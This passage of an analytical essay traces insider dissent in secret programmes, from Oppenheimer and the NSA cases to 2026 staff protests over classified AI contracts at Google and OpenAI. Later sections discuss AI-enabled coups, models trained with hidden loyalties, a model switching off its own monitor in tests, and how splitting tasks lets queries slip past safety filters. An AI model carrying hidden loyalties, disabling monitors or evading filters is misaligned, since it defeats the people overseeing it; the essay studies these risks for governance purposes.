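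The majority of the commissioners said they based their decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations, not on his advice about the hydrogen bomb. The false account would have troubled any security board. But the original charges had listed his advice, so other government scientists had reason to fear that an unpopular opinion could be used against them. Oppenheimer could still speak in public, but he had lost access to secret information and most of his influence over weapons policy.

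The Energy Department, which had inherited the commission's responsibilities, vacated the decision in December 2022, when Oppenheimer had been dead for 55 years. Granholm (2022), in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, called the process flawed and acknowledged that it had violated the commission's own regulations.

### The resignation threats of March 2004

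In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect communications without the court orders that surveillance law normally required. He had to renew the programme about every 45 days, and each time the Attorney General certified that it was lawful. For the first year and a half, only three people at the Justice Department outside the FBI knew about it, including John Yoo, who wrote the legal opinions supporting it.

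Yoo left in 2003. Two lawyers who took over the work, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, found serious errors in his opinions. They concluded that they could not defend the programme's bulk collection of internet metadata (records of who contacted whom, without the content of the messages). The need-to-know rule had kept other lawyers, who might have spotted the weaknesses earlier, from seeing Yoo's reasoning.

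In March 2004 the Attorney General, John Ashcroft, was in intensive care, and his deputy, James Comey, who was exercising his powers, refused to sign the next certification. On the night of March 10 two senior White House officials went to the hospital to ask Ashcroft to sign instead. Comey got there first, and Ashcroft told the officials that he shared Comey's objections and that Comey was in charge.

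Bush renewed the programme the next day without the Justice Department's approval. Comey drafted a resignation letter, and FBI director Robert Mueller, Goldsmith and several other officials were also ready to resign. On March 12 Bush met Comey and Mueller separately and agreed to change the programme. A week later he decided to stop the bulk collection of internet metadata. He later wrote that he had thought of the 1973 Justice Department resignations, which badly damaged President Nixon.

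These officials could put pressure on Bush without revealing a secret. If the FBI director and the acting Attorney General had resigned together in an election year, journalists and Congress would have demanded an explanation. Comey's refusal to sign might also have made everyone asked to carry out the programme wonder whether it was legal.

But Comey and his colleagues won only a narrow victory. They objected more to the legal basis for the collection than to the collection itself, and in July 2004 the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance allowed the NSA to resume it under a different law. *The New York Times* first revealed the wider programme to the public in December 2005. It reported Comey's refusal and the hospital visit on January 1, 2006, and Comey described them to the Senate in 2007. The role of internet metadata became public only in 2013, through documents that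 Edward Snowden leaked.

### Thomas Drake

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, thought the agency was wasting more than a billion dollars on Trailblazer, a project to analyse communications data, after rejecting a cheaper system with better privacy protections. He also believed that the NSA's warrantless surveillance was illegal. He complained to his superiors and spoke to congressional investigators. In 2002 several former NSA officials and a congressional staff member asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate Trailblazer, and Drake became an important witness.

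The inspector general's report, issued at the end of 2004, supported much of the complaint but was classified. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, though it continued the surveillance. The project was already failing, so it is difficult to say how much the complaint contributed to its end.

Drake then contacted a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun* and gave her information about mismanagement, all of which he says was unclassified. In 2007 the FBI searched his home and the homes of people who had signed the Trailblazer complaint, looking for the source of the *New York Times* story on surveillance. Prosecutors charged him in 2010 with ten offences, which together carried up to 35 years in prison. Five were Espionage Act counts for keeping defence documents at home. His lawyers argued that some of those documents related to his cooperation with the inspector general.

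In June 2011, days before the trial, prosecutors dropped all ten charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to a minor offence of misusing a government computer. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation and community service, and criticised the government for putting him through years of uncertainty. By then Drake had lost his career and was working in an Apple shop. John Crane, a former official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had given the complainants' names to the Justice Department.

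The government prosecuted Drake over documents, not his complaints, and maintained that he had broken the rules on handling them. But an NSA employee who followed the case could easily have concluded that official channels were unsafe. Snowden has cited Drake's experience as a reason he went to journalists.

### Edward Snowden

In 2013 Snowden was working at an NSA site in Hawaii for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. He copied a very large number of classified documents and gave many of them to journalists. The first story, in June, revealed a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls.

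Some people outside the NSA had already known about this programme and objected to it. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, which oversees the NSA, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had interpreted its surveillance powers, but he could not explain what he meant. In March 2013 the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, told him at a public hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Wyden knew this was untrue, but even with a security clearance and a national audience, he could not publicly correct Clapper without revealing a secret.

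Snowden says he raised his concerns with colleagues and supervisors. The NSA found only an email asking a legal question, and the House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that he had not tried the official channels. The law protecting intelligence contractors from retaliation was not passed until 2018. Even a sympathetic inspector general might have replied that the secret court had approved the phone programme.

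The leak made it possible to challenge that approval. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a case about a different surveillance power because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to monitor them. After the Verizon order appeared, the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could prove that the NSA was collecting its call records. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised. A month later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and allowed independent lawyers to argue before the secret court. The NSA also ran PRISM, a programme that collected foreign targets' messages from American internet companies. Congress renewed the power behind it in 2018 and 2024.

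The harm from Snowden's leaks is still disputed. Officials said terrorist groups and foreign governments changed how they communicated. The House committee called the damage tremendous and found that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. His supporters reply that the government has published little evidence of specific harm. Most of the details are classified, so neither side can settle the matter in public.

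The benefits and the harm of Snowden's leaks came partly from different documents. If he had leaked only the Verizon order, he might have achieved much of the legal change with far less damage to foreign intelligence, though he would still have committed a crime. The Justice Department charged him with theft and two offences under espionage laws, and he has lived in Russia since 2013.

### What made some objections effective?

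The Chicago scientists far outnumbered the officials who threatened to resign in 2004. But Truman didn't need the scientists' approval to use the bomb, and by July 1945 he no longer needed most of their labour. Bush could renew his surveillance programme without Comey's signature, but only by openly overriding his own Justice Department, and the officials he overruled would probably have resigned.

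Even a senior official's objection could fail. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, sat on the Interim Committee and dissented from its advice to bomb Japan without warning. He left his post on July 1, 1945 and got a meeting with Truman, where, according to Gest, he argued that the United States would not have to invade Japan. Bard had the access that Szilard wanted, but Truman could proceed without him, and his departure caused no public crisis.

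Having many objectors helped when outsiders could see how many there were. In July 1945 Nichols could describe a divided group of scientists as supporters of the official plan, but in October members of Congress could hear from the scientists directly, and voters could put pressure on Congress. Google staff who objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, could also organise openly, as the next section describes.

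Taking an objection outside the chain of command helped only if the person who heard it could act. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, reached an inspector general who could investigate wasteful spending but could not stop the president's surveillance programme. Senator Ron Wyden could question officials but could not publish the classified information. The courts and Congress restricted the NSA's bulk collection of phone records only after it became public.

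Timing also affected whether objections were heard. The Franck Report was written ten days after the Interim Committee's recommendation, and the petition reached Stimson's office five days before Hiroshima. Comey, by contrast, objected just as the programme needed renewal. A safety researcher would similarly have a better chance of being heard before her managers approved a model than after the military had begun to rely on it.

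Most researchers at a frontier lab are closer to the petition's signers than to Comey. They may be hard to replace, but officials do not need their signatures to deploy a model. The head of a lab or its chief scientist might have enough standing to cause a crisis by resigning, if the public noticed. A researcher whose name and work were secret would have much less power, even if her expertise were just as valuable.

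### Objections that never became public

These cases are not representative. We know about Rotblat because he lived for decades after the war and published his reasons. If he had died earlier, we would have only the official explanation, that he left because he was worried about his wife. Other scientists may have left with similar cover stories, so Holdren's description of him as the only one who left on moral grounds can refer only to known cases.

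Many failed objections probably left even less evidence. The military stopped people at Oak Ridge from signing the petition, and nobody at Los Alamos had the chance to, so historians can't count how many people at either site would have signed.

Some successful objections may be hidden as well. The public did not learn about the March 2004 confrontation for almost two years, and might never have learned about it if the press had not uncovered it. A manager who quietly drops a dangerous plan after a subordinate objects has little reason to record it, and any record could stay classified. The known cases can therefore help explain why particular objections succeeded or failed, but we cannot infer from them how often objections work inside secret programmes.

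## What happened when AI lab staff objected to classified contracts?

The Google employees who objected to military AI in 2018 could organise openly, which the Chicago scientists of 1945 could not. They were protesting against Project Maven, which gave the Pentagon AI software to pick out objects in drone footage. Roughly 4,000 employees signed an internal petition and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. In response, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and let the contract expire in March 2019. The contract was worth only a few million dollars, and the Pentagon continued the programme with Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments.

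A smaller protest that year concerned secret work more directly. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", a system with no connection to outside networks. Google needed one to compete for sensitive government contracts, and managers postponed it. Like James Comey in 2004, the engineers withheld something their superiors needed, but they won only a delay. By May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), Google was selling an air-gapped system authorised for classified Defense Department work. Customers could run Google's Gemini models on it at the Top Secret level.

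### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

At the start of 2026, Anthropic was the only frontier lab whose models the Pentagon had approved for its classified networks. It had won a $200 million contract in July 2025. Anthropic did not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". Officials argued that a commercial supplier should not dictate how the military uses a product in wartime.

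Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. Hegseth designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government had reserved for foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026). Military suppliers would have to certify that they did not use Claude.

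Anthropic was willing to do classified work and objected only to the terms. Its leaders also chose to object without employees having to force them. But Anthropic's punishment showed managers at other labs how their companies might suffer if they gave in to employees who wanted the same limits.

The courts have so far disagreed. In California, Judge Lin called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". But the government had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld that designation two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

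On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also said Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20 Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The panel's ruling stands until the full court agrees to a rehearing.

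### OpenAI takes the work

On the afternoon of Anthropic's deadline, Sam Altman told OpenAI employees at a company meeting that a deal with the Pentagon was emerging. He announced it a few hours later, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), so employees who disagreed had one evening to organise.

OpenAI set out the terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon could use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI would run the models on cloud servers, not on drones or other military equipment. It would also control the "safety stack", the filters and other safeguards that check what users ask and what the models answer. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work with the government, and cleared safety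 and alignment researchers would be "in the loop".

The weapons clause was narrower than OpenAI's summary. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes that policy. OpenAI said the contract referred to the laws and policies in force at the time, so later changes would not weaken the restriction.

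On March 2 OpenAI announced two changes. The contract now explicitly prohibited deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The first change has substance because it prohibits something that is probably legal. Legal experts say current law lets the government buy such data and analyse it with AI.

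OpenAI made these changes after three days of intense criticism from inside and outside the company. About 100 of its employees had signed a letter with some 800 Google employees supporting Anthropic's position. Removals of the ChatGPT app had reportedly risen 295 percent. Altman later called the company's actions "opportunistic and sloppy". We can't separate the employees' influence from the customers', but this is the clearest case in 2026 of a lab changing a classified contract after its staff objected.

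The revision did not satisfy Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's robotics and consumer hardware work for 16 months. She resigned on March 7. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected mainly to how the company had made the decision, and Altman had admitted that the deal was rushed. OpenAI replied that the agreement created a workable path for responsible national security uses and said the company would keep talking to employees.

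Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, gave the deal a qualified defence in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), writing for himself, not the company. He would have preferred that OpenAI avoid weapons and spying altogether. But he thought the contract let the company build its own safeguards, and that the publicity might lead the industry to measure the risk of mass surveillance as carefully as that of biological weapons. He warned that it was too soon to declare victory, because success depended on how well the safeguards worked.

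Barak also noted that classified work makes abuse harder to find, and that the public might never have heard of the NSA's overreach without Snowden. He added that authoritarian governments have needed many people to watch and control their citizens, and that some of those people leak or disobey. He warned that a government that replaced them with AI agents would have fewer employees who could object.

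### The letter from Google's staff

Google's employees got more warning than OpenAI's. On February 26, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, urged colleagues in an internal discussion channel to stand with Anthropic. He describes the campaign that followed in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Within a day or two, about 250 colleagues signed a private petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, along with AI professionals from competing labs.

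The brief seems to have had some effect. In March *The New York Times* reported that the Maven protest had made some Pentagon officials reluctant to rely on Google, and that the employees' signatures had added to their worries. The officials feared that Google might agree to a deal and later back out. An employee protest can therefore delay a contract by making the customer nervous, even if it does not persuade the employer.

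Turner also drafted 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules and sent them to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff. Turner says one of them sent him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but told him an answer would take months. Senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal.

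On April 27, Google employees sent an open letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported it that day. Early reports put the number of signatures at more than 560 or 580, and it soon passed 600. By May 4, one DeepMind researcher put it at around 1,000. About two-fifths of the early signers worked in Google's AI division and a similar share in its cloud business, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*. The early signers included at least 18 senior staff. A third of the signers withheld their names, some out of fear of retaliation.

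The letter's signers argued that on an isolated classified network, Google could not see what questions the military asked its models or what it did with the answers, so harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Since no contract term would let employees check, they concluded that Google should refuse all classified work, something Anthropic had never done. Turner thought this was the wrong place to draw the line, but he signed because he preferred it to having no line.

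News came out that night that Google had already signed a deal. Turner learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a Signal group chat, and he says the company never announced it internally. The contract allowed the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that this language did not bind the Pentagon.

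Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, said that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Altman had told OpenAI's staff nearly the opposite, that the government would not force the company to override a model's refusal. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might weaken its promises.

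Google's management told employees in a memo that the company "proudly" worked with the US military and planned to continue. The DeepMind researcher who counted the signatures said the company's only response to staff concerns was a memo that did not explicitly mention the agreement. Some colleagues still did not know the agreement existed. Hassabis had already given the main argument for such work in 2025, when Google dropped its promise not to build weapons. He said that several companies now had powerful models and that American companies had a duty to help defend the country.

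Turner's public reaction was "Shameful", and he resigned. In his essay he criticises senior colleagues who signed the 2018 weapons pledge but stayed, and argues that they should leave, renounce the pledge or explain how they can keep it. He thinks Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to quit, and he infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never made the threat. That inference is weak, because Pichai might have signed despite such a threat.

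### Resignations and a union at DeepMind

In early May, Google DeepMind employees in London asked the company to recognise two unions that would represent about 1,000 people. The Communication Workers Union said 98 percent of its members at DeepMind supported the bid. Nolan (2026) points out in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that the rest of the workforce had not voted. The workers wanted Google to restore its old promise on weapons, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. A right to refuse would protect employees who object to lawful projects, whom American whistleblower law mostly does not protect.

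René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security at Google, resigned in June, saying management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Dean left in August, as Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan 2026) connects the upheaval at DeepMind with other problems. Turner acknowledges that no public evidence links Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

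Two more researchers resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch said Google's oversight was not good enough to deploy AI safely in military and classified settings. He said the company seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses and little knowledge of them. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had stopped working the day after news of the April deal broke, using sick leave and holiday. According to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Liguori objected to what Google was already doing, including its work for Israel's military, whereas Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic over what AI might do in future.

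Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, she could never criticise Google for the rest of her life. She spoke anyway because she did not think that stating facts was criticism. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"; 王, 2026) relays an interview in which she also described colleagues who feared retaliation and felt watched. Google replied that it had safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation. Liguori was relying on the company being unlikely to sue her over such statements. A cleared employee could not safely make the same assumption about disclosing classified facts.

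### Why did protest achieve less than in 2018?

| Case | Known protest | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | About 4,000 signatures and at least 12 resignations | Google let the Maven contract expire and promised not to build weapons |
| OpenAI, 2026 | About 100 signatures on the joint letter with Google staff, and Kalinowski's resignation | OpenAI added a limit on surveillance and excluded intelligence agencies |
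| Google, 2026 | Around 1,000 signatures and at least four resignations by people who criticised the deal | Officials hesitated in March, but Google has reported no change to the contract |

Google's protesters may have had one other success in 2026. Turner notes that the company stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. But the reviewers may have objected to the contract without any pressure from employees.

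Company secrecy explains part of the difference. OpenAI published extracts from its contract, critics found weaknesses in them, and the company revised the text within three days. Google published nothing, so its employees had to rely on press reports to organise, and some never heard about the letter. But OpenAI also faced angry customers and had just taken over work from a rival that the government was punishing, so publishing the terms might not have been enough to change Google's contract.

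Classification, as distinct from company secrecy, also weakened the protest. The Maven protesters could object to a particular use, the analysis of drone video. The 2026 contract covered any lawful use, and the uses would be secret, so employees had to argue about what might happen, and managers could ask for their trust. Even a company that insists on limits may not learn whether the military kept to them. Turner writes that Anthropic's chief executive does not know what role, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

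Layoffs are a less convincing explanation. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, says cost-cutting across the industry has left workers with less influence. That probably discouraged ordinary engineers from signing, but it cannot explain why Google ignored its leading AI researchers, whom competitors were eager to hire. Turner, for example, turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

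Laura Nolan also says Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. Those restrictions must have made it harder to reach people outside DeepMind. Still, Turner gathered 250 signatures in a day or two, partly by privately contacting colleagues who had reacted to his message with a heart. The organisers of the April letter then found hundreds more. Google's managers went ahead even though they knew that many employees objected.

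Google could also defend its decision by citing competitors. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted similar terms, and on May 1 the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, that had agreements for classified networks. If Google had refused, the military would have used another company's models. Competition helps explain why a protest at one company rarely stops a military programme. But the Pentagon replaced Google in 2018 too, so competition doesn't fully explain why Google gave in to its staff then and not in 2026.

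Google was under new pressure from the government. In January the Pentagon had given its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use", and Google had seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused. But this pressure alone does not explain the contract Google signed. If the experts are right that the contract's terms were weaker than OpenAI's, Google conceded more than the Pentagon had required of a competitor two months earlier. Google could at least have asked for OpenAI's terms, which OpenAI says it had urged the government to offer every lab.

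The most important change was probably in what Google's leaders wanted. In December 2022 the company won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme. It removed the promise on weapons from its principles in February 2025, a year before the ultimatum to Anthropic. By March 2026 it was supplying AI agents to a Pentagon workforce of three million for unclassified work. Protesters were now asking Google to reverse a strategy, whereas in 2018 they had asked it to give up a few million dollars and a line of business it had barely entered.

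All of these disputes took place before classification could restrict what the people involved said. No one has published how many of the protesters held clearances, but most probably did not. Liguori, an Italian living in London, could not ordinarily have got an American clearance. The protesters learned about the deals from journalists, a company meeting or a group chat, and they argued about terms that were mostly public. Their experience shows that stopping a lab from accepting classified work is hard even for people who can speak freely.

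### What could cleared staff "in the loop" do about a breach?

OpenAI's answer to the problem raised in the Google letter is to put some of its own cleared researchers "in the loop", where they could see evidence that the letter's signers could not. OpenAI has not explained what "in the loop" means. The researchers might examine individual uses, receive alerts from the filters, or only advise on how to improve the model, in which case they might never see a breach.

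The filters could help them find large-scale abuse. Barak argues that filters need not be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because it involves so many queries. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter flags each forbidden query with an independent chance of one in 1,000. Then 10,000 queries would produce ten flags on average, and the chance of no flags would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A single forbidden request, such as one to choose a target without human approval, would escape 999 times in 1,000. If an analyst split the surveillance work into small tasks that looked like ordinary data processing, the filter might also miss every query for the same reason, making 10,000 queries as hard to spot as one.

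Suppose a cleared OpenAI researcher discovers that an Army unit is using the model to track Americans through location data bought from a broker. The contract forbids this. She could change the filter to block such queries, if she has the authority and her managers agree. None of the people who signed the Google letter had a comparable power. She could also tell a cleared executive, who could complain to the Pentagon or end the contract.

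She could also report the tracking to the Defense Department's inspector general. But the law protects contractors' staff when they report violations of law or serious misconduct, and buying and analysing the data may be legal. She might have to argue that officials had abused their authority by ignoring the contract. She could go to prison for telling a journalist, and if she resigned, she could no longer watch for further breaches.

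If a researcher complained that the government had broken the contract, her influence would depend largely on her managers. They would have to choose between enforcing the contract and keeping an important customer, and they would remember what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government broke it, but does not expect that to happen. Because the department accused of the breach also decides whether the researcher keeps her clearance, she would need unusual confidence in both the department and her employer to press the complaint.

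The government has since become more hostile to companies that keep this kind of control. Trump's June memorandum told agencies to prevent suppliers from disabling or substantially changing the AI systems the military depends on. OpenAI has not said whether its March terms still apply. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals panel in Anthropic's case accepted the government's argument that a company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. By that reasoning, a researcher who can tighten a filter when she sees a breach could count as part of the risk.

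## Could insider checks be kept alive inside a classified AI project?

The government argued that Anthropic, as a supplier able to interfere with its own models, was a security risk. Some researchers worry more about the opposite risk, that so few people might understand or control the most capable models that nobody could stop a leader who misused them. They want staff to still be able to object if the work becomes secret. Their opponents doubt that secrecy is the main problem. Some of the proposed safeguards would also slow a project down or make it easier to sabotage.

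### The argument that secrecy leaves too few people

A coup normally needs soldiers to obey the plotters and officials to keep working for them, so it can fail if enough people refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them, or keep the best systems for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves. They could also build systems with hidden loyalties, which would pass every inspection and later act for one person.

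Hidden loyalties could start inside an AI project. In a scenario Forethought published in April 2025, the project's head replaces the human researchers with obedient AI systems and tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation designs the one after it, and eventually the military buys drones that run on AI descended from it. At an ordinary lab, human engineers would have to help with this, and any of them could refuse or tell someone. The scenario depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields, far beyond the systems available when it was published.

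Forethought thinks a single national project would increase the danger. Nobody outside it would know enough to check its models for hidden loyalties, and no rival would have models that could monitor them. With no competitors for customers, the project would also have less reason to share its best systems. But Forethought concedes that centralising the work could slow the race between companies, pay for more safety research and protect model weights from theft. It advises governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

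Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI equity to stay free to criticise the company, was more worried about mistakes. In his 2025 AI Futures Project essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicted that a lab's leaders would keep AGI secret for months because they feared a public backlash, faster rivals or a government shutdown. Only a few dozen people would be assigned to test whether the systems could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. He thought the most likely result was superhuman AI that this group wrongly believed was aligned.

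Kokotajlo also expected labs to tell the president early, and thought this would make whistleblowing harder. A whistleblower could alarm a White House that knew nothing into shutting the project down, but a president who had already agreed to help keep the technology from China would probably see her as a traitor. He might also be reluctant to bring in outside experts to check her claims, because each of them could leak.

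The secret talks about cryptography in 2026 fit only half of this forecast. The labs did tell the administration before they told the public, but officials then asked them to pause, which shows that an informed White House can restrain a lab as well as shield it.

Dean Ball was more concerned about the public than about employees. He was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and in June 2026 he was about to join OpenAI. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he criticised that month's executive order for putting the testing of new models under a classified process run mainly by the intelligence agencies. He said a government monopoly on frontier AI was potentially "how we get very scary outcomes from a civil liberties perspective", whoever was president.

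Ball also thought secrecy would lead to worse decisions. In his view, a country works out how to handle a new technology by having many people think about it at once, and "when you centralize everything and make it private, it's much more brittle". He said about 20 people, most of whom knew little about AI, had improvised the new system. He did not blame them, but he wanted Congress involved and more of the process in public. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise describes a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access to AI out of open politics.

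Ball's new employer would lose business under a government monopoly, so he had an interest in opposing one. But part of what he feared soon happened. By December, the administration had reportedly held back several models without telling the public.

### Would a state project have better checks than a private lab?

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks private labs are the more dangerous choice. In *Situational Awareness* he wrote that an unvetted employee could go rogue at a lab without anyone noticing, and that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He added that the labs' special governance structures had collapsed at their first test, presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. By contrast, he argued, courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the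 American government for hundreds of years.

He is right that private labs can be secretive. Google never announced its classified contract to its staff, and Forethought thinks AI project leaders are the people most likely to plant hidden loyalties. But a company normally can't have an employee sent to prison for telling a newspaper that its model is dangerous. Moving the work into a state project might put a reckless executive under better control, but it would also make exposing him riskier for his staff.

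The argument about theft is harder to settle, partly because "openness" can mean several things. Kokotajlo wants labs to publish test scores for their best internal models, but not the model weights. They would also publish a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the models. Employees could criticise the safety case on social media without showing their posts to the company first. Kokotajlo estimated that these measures would multiply the brainpower checking for danger by 10 to 1,000.

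Readers challenged Kokotajlo in the forum comments on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. One argued that the proposed disclosures would show competitors which research directions work and help them raise money. Kokotajlo had written that China would find out through spies anyway, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. But the reader was worried about other American companies, which probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the United States. A later comment suggested that, to guard against misuse, people with AI assistance could check about one in every 1,000 of the outside researchers' transcripts.

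The harm from openness therefore depends on what a lab reveals. A training method can help a rival at once, while news that a model switched off its own monitor in 4 of 20 tests is much less useful. Outsiders need test results like this to judge the danger.

Another reader doubted that openness would spread power. On this view, whoever chooses a superintelligence's goals, whether a lab's leaders or the president, will hold the power, and the future will depend on how that small group settles its disagreements. If so, it matters even more whether people inside the group can object.

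Aschenbrenner's faith in state institutions is easier to test. Courts rarely review clearance decisions, and the president can fire the inspectors general who are supposed to investigate complaints. Congress cannot oversee a project it does not know about, and Kokotajlo notes that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing funding. Even Gladstone AI, which wants far tighter security at the labs, wrote in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this".

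Aschenbrenner's example of the generals also depends on people still carrying out the orders. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Their refusal supports his view that a state's own staff can protect it, but no one would have had the chance to refuse if the army had been made up of obedient machines.

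### When AI does the work

Automation could remove objectors from a commercial lab as well as from a secret project. Suppose AI systems take over most of the research at a private lab, and its research staff falls from 1,000 to 50. Even without classification, the lab might then have as few people who could notice a hidden loyalty as the compartmented project in the earlier calculation. The remaining researchers would also have less bargaining power, because a company whose AI systems can do a researcher's job has little reason to fear her resignation.

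Automation also reduces the number of people a project needs, so classification can't be blamed for every lost objector. But the two changes make each other worse, because classification stops the people who remain from asking outsiders for help. A worried engineer at an automated commercial lab could still give an interview, but in an automated classified project she might be able to tell only an inspector general and the people she was worried about.

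AI systems could also help expose abuses. They write out much of their reasoning and leave records, so Forethought thinks they are in principle easier to audit than people. It suggests that agencies log all use of AI, and that software report suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. Developers could train models to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup.

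Whoever controls a model's training can remove these measures or add an exception for themselves. Forethought therefore wants separate human teams to control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. That would keep some people in a position to object, but it would also slow research.

### A formal process for dissent

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance about how to make a government-run project less dangerous if one happened. It takes no position on whether the government should run one. Several of its proposals would give employees more formal power than they have at any lab today.

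For arguments inside the project, her model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power plants. An NRC employee who thinks the agency has misjudged a plant's safety can file a "differing professional opinion". Three people review it, ideally experts on the subject from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal their decision. The process aims to settle the objection, while some agencies' dissent channels only make sure that leaders hear it. This suits a technical dispute about whether a test shows that an AI model is hiding its abilities.

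In a classified project, the panel would let an employee show her evidence to experts from another team, which the need-to-know rule would otherwise make difficult. The members would already have clearances, so the process would add little risk of a leak. The main security drawback would be delay, if the project had to wait for the panel's decision. The process could fail if managers chose friendly reviewers, or if the agency refused to give the reviewers access to the right compartment.

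Employees may also be afraid to use a dissent channel. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing ones, and that managers have occasionally retaliated even where the agency forbids it. The Office of Special Counsel says it is "untested" whether whistleblower law covers people who use them.

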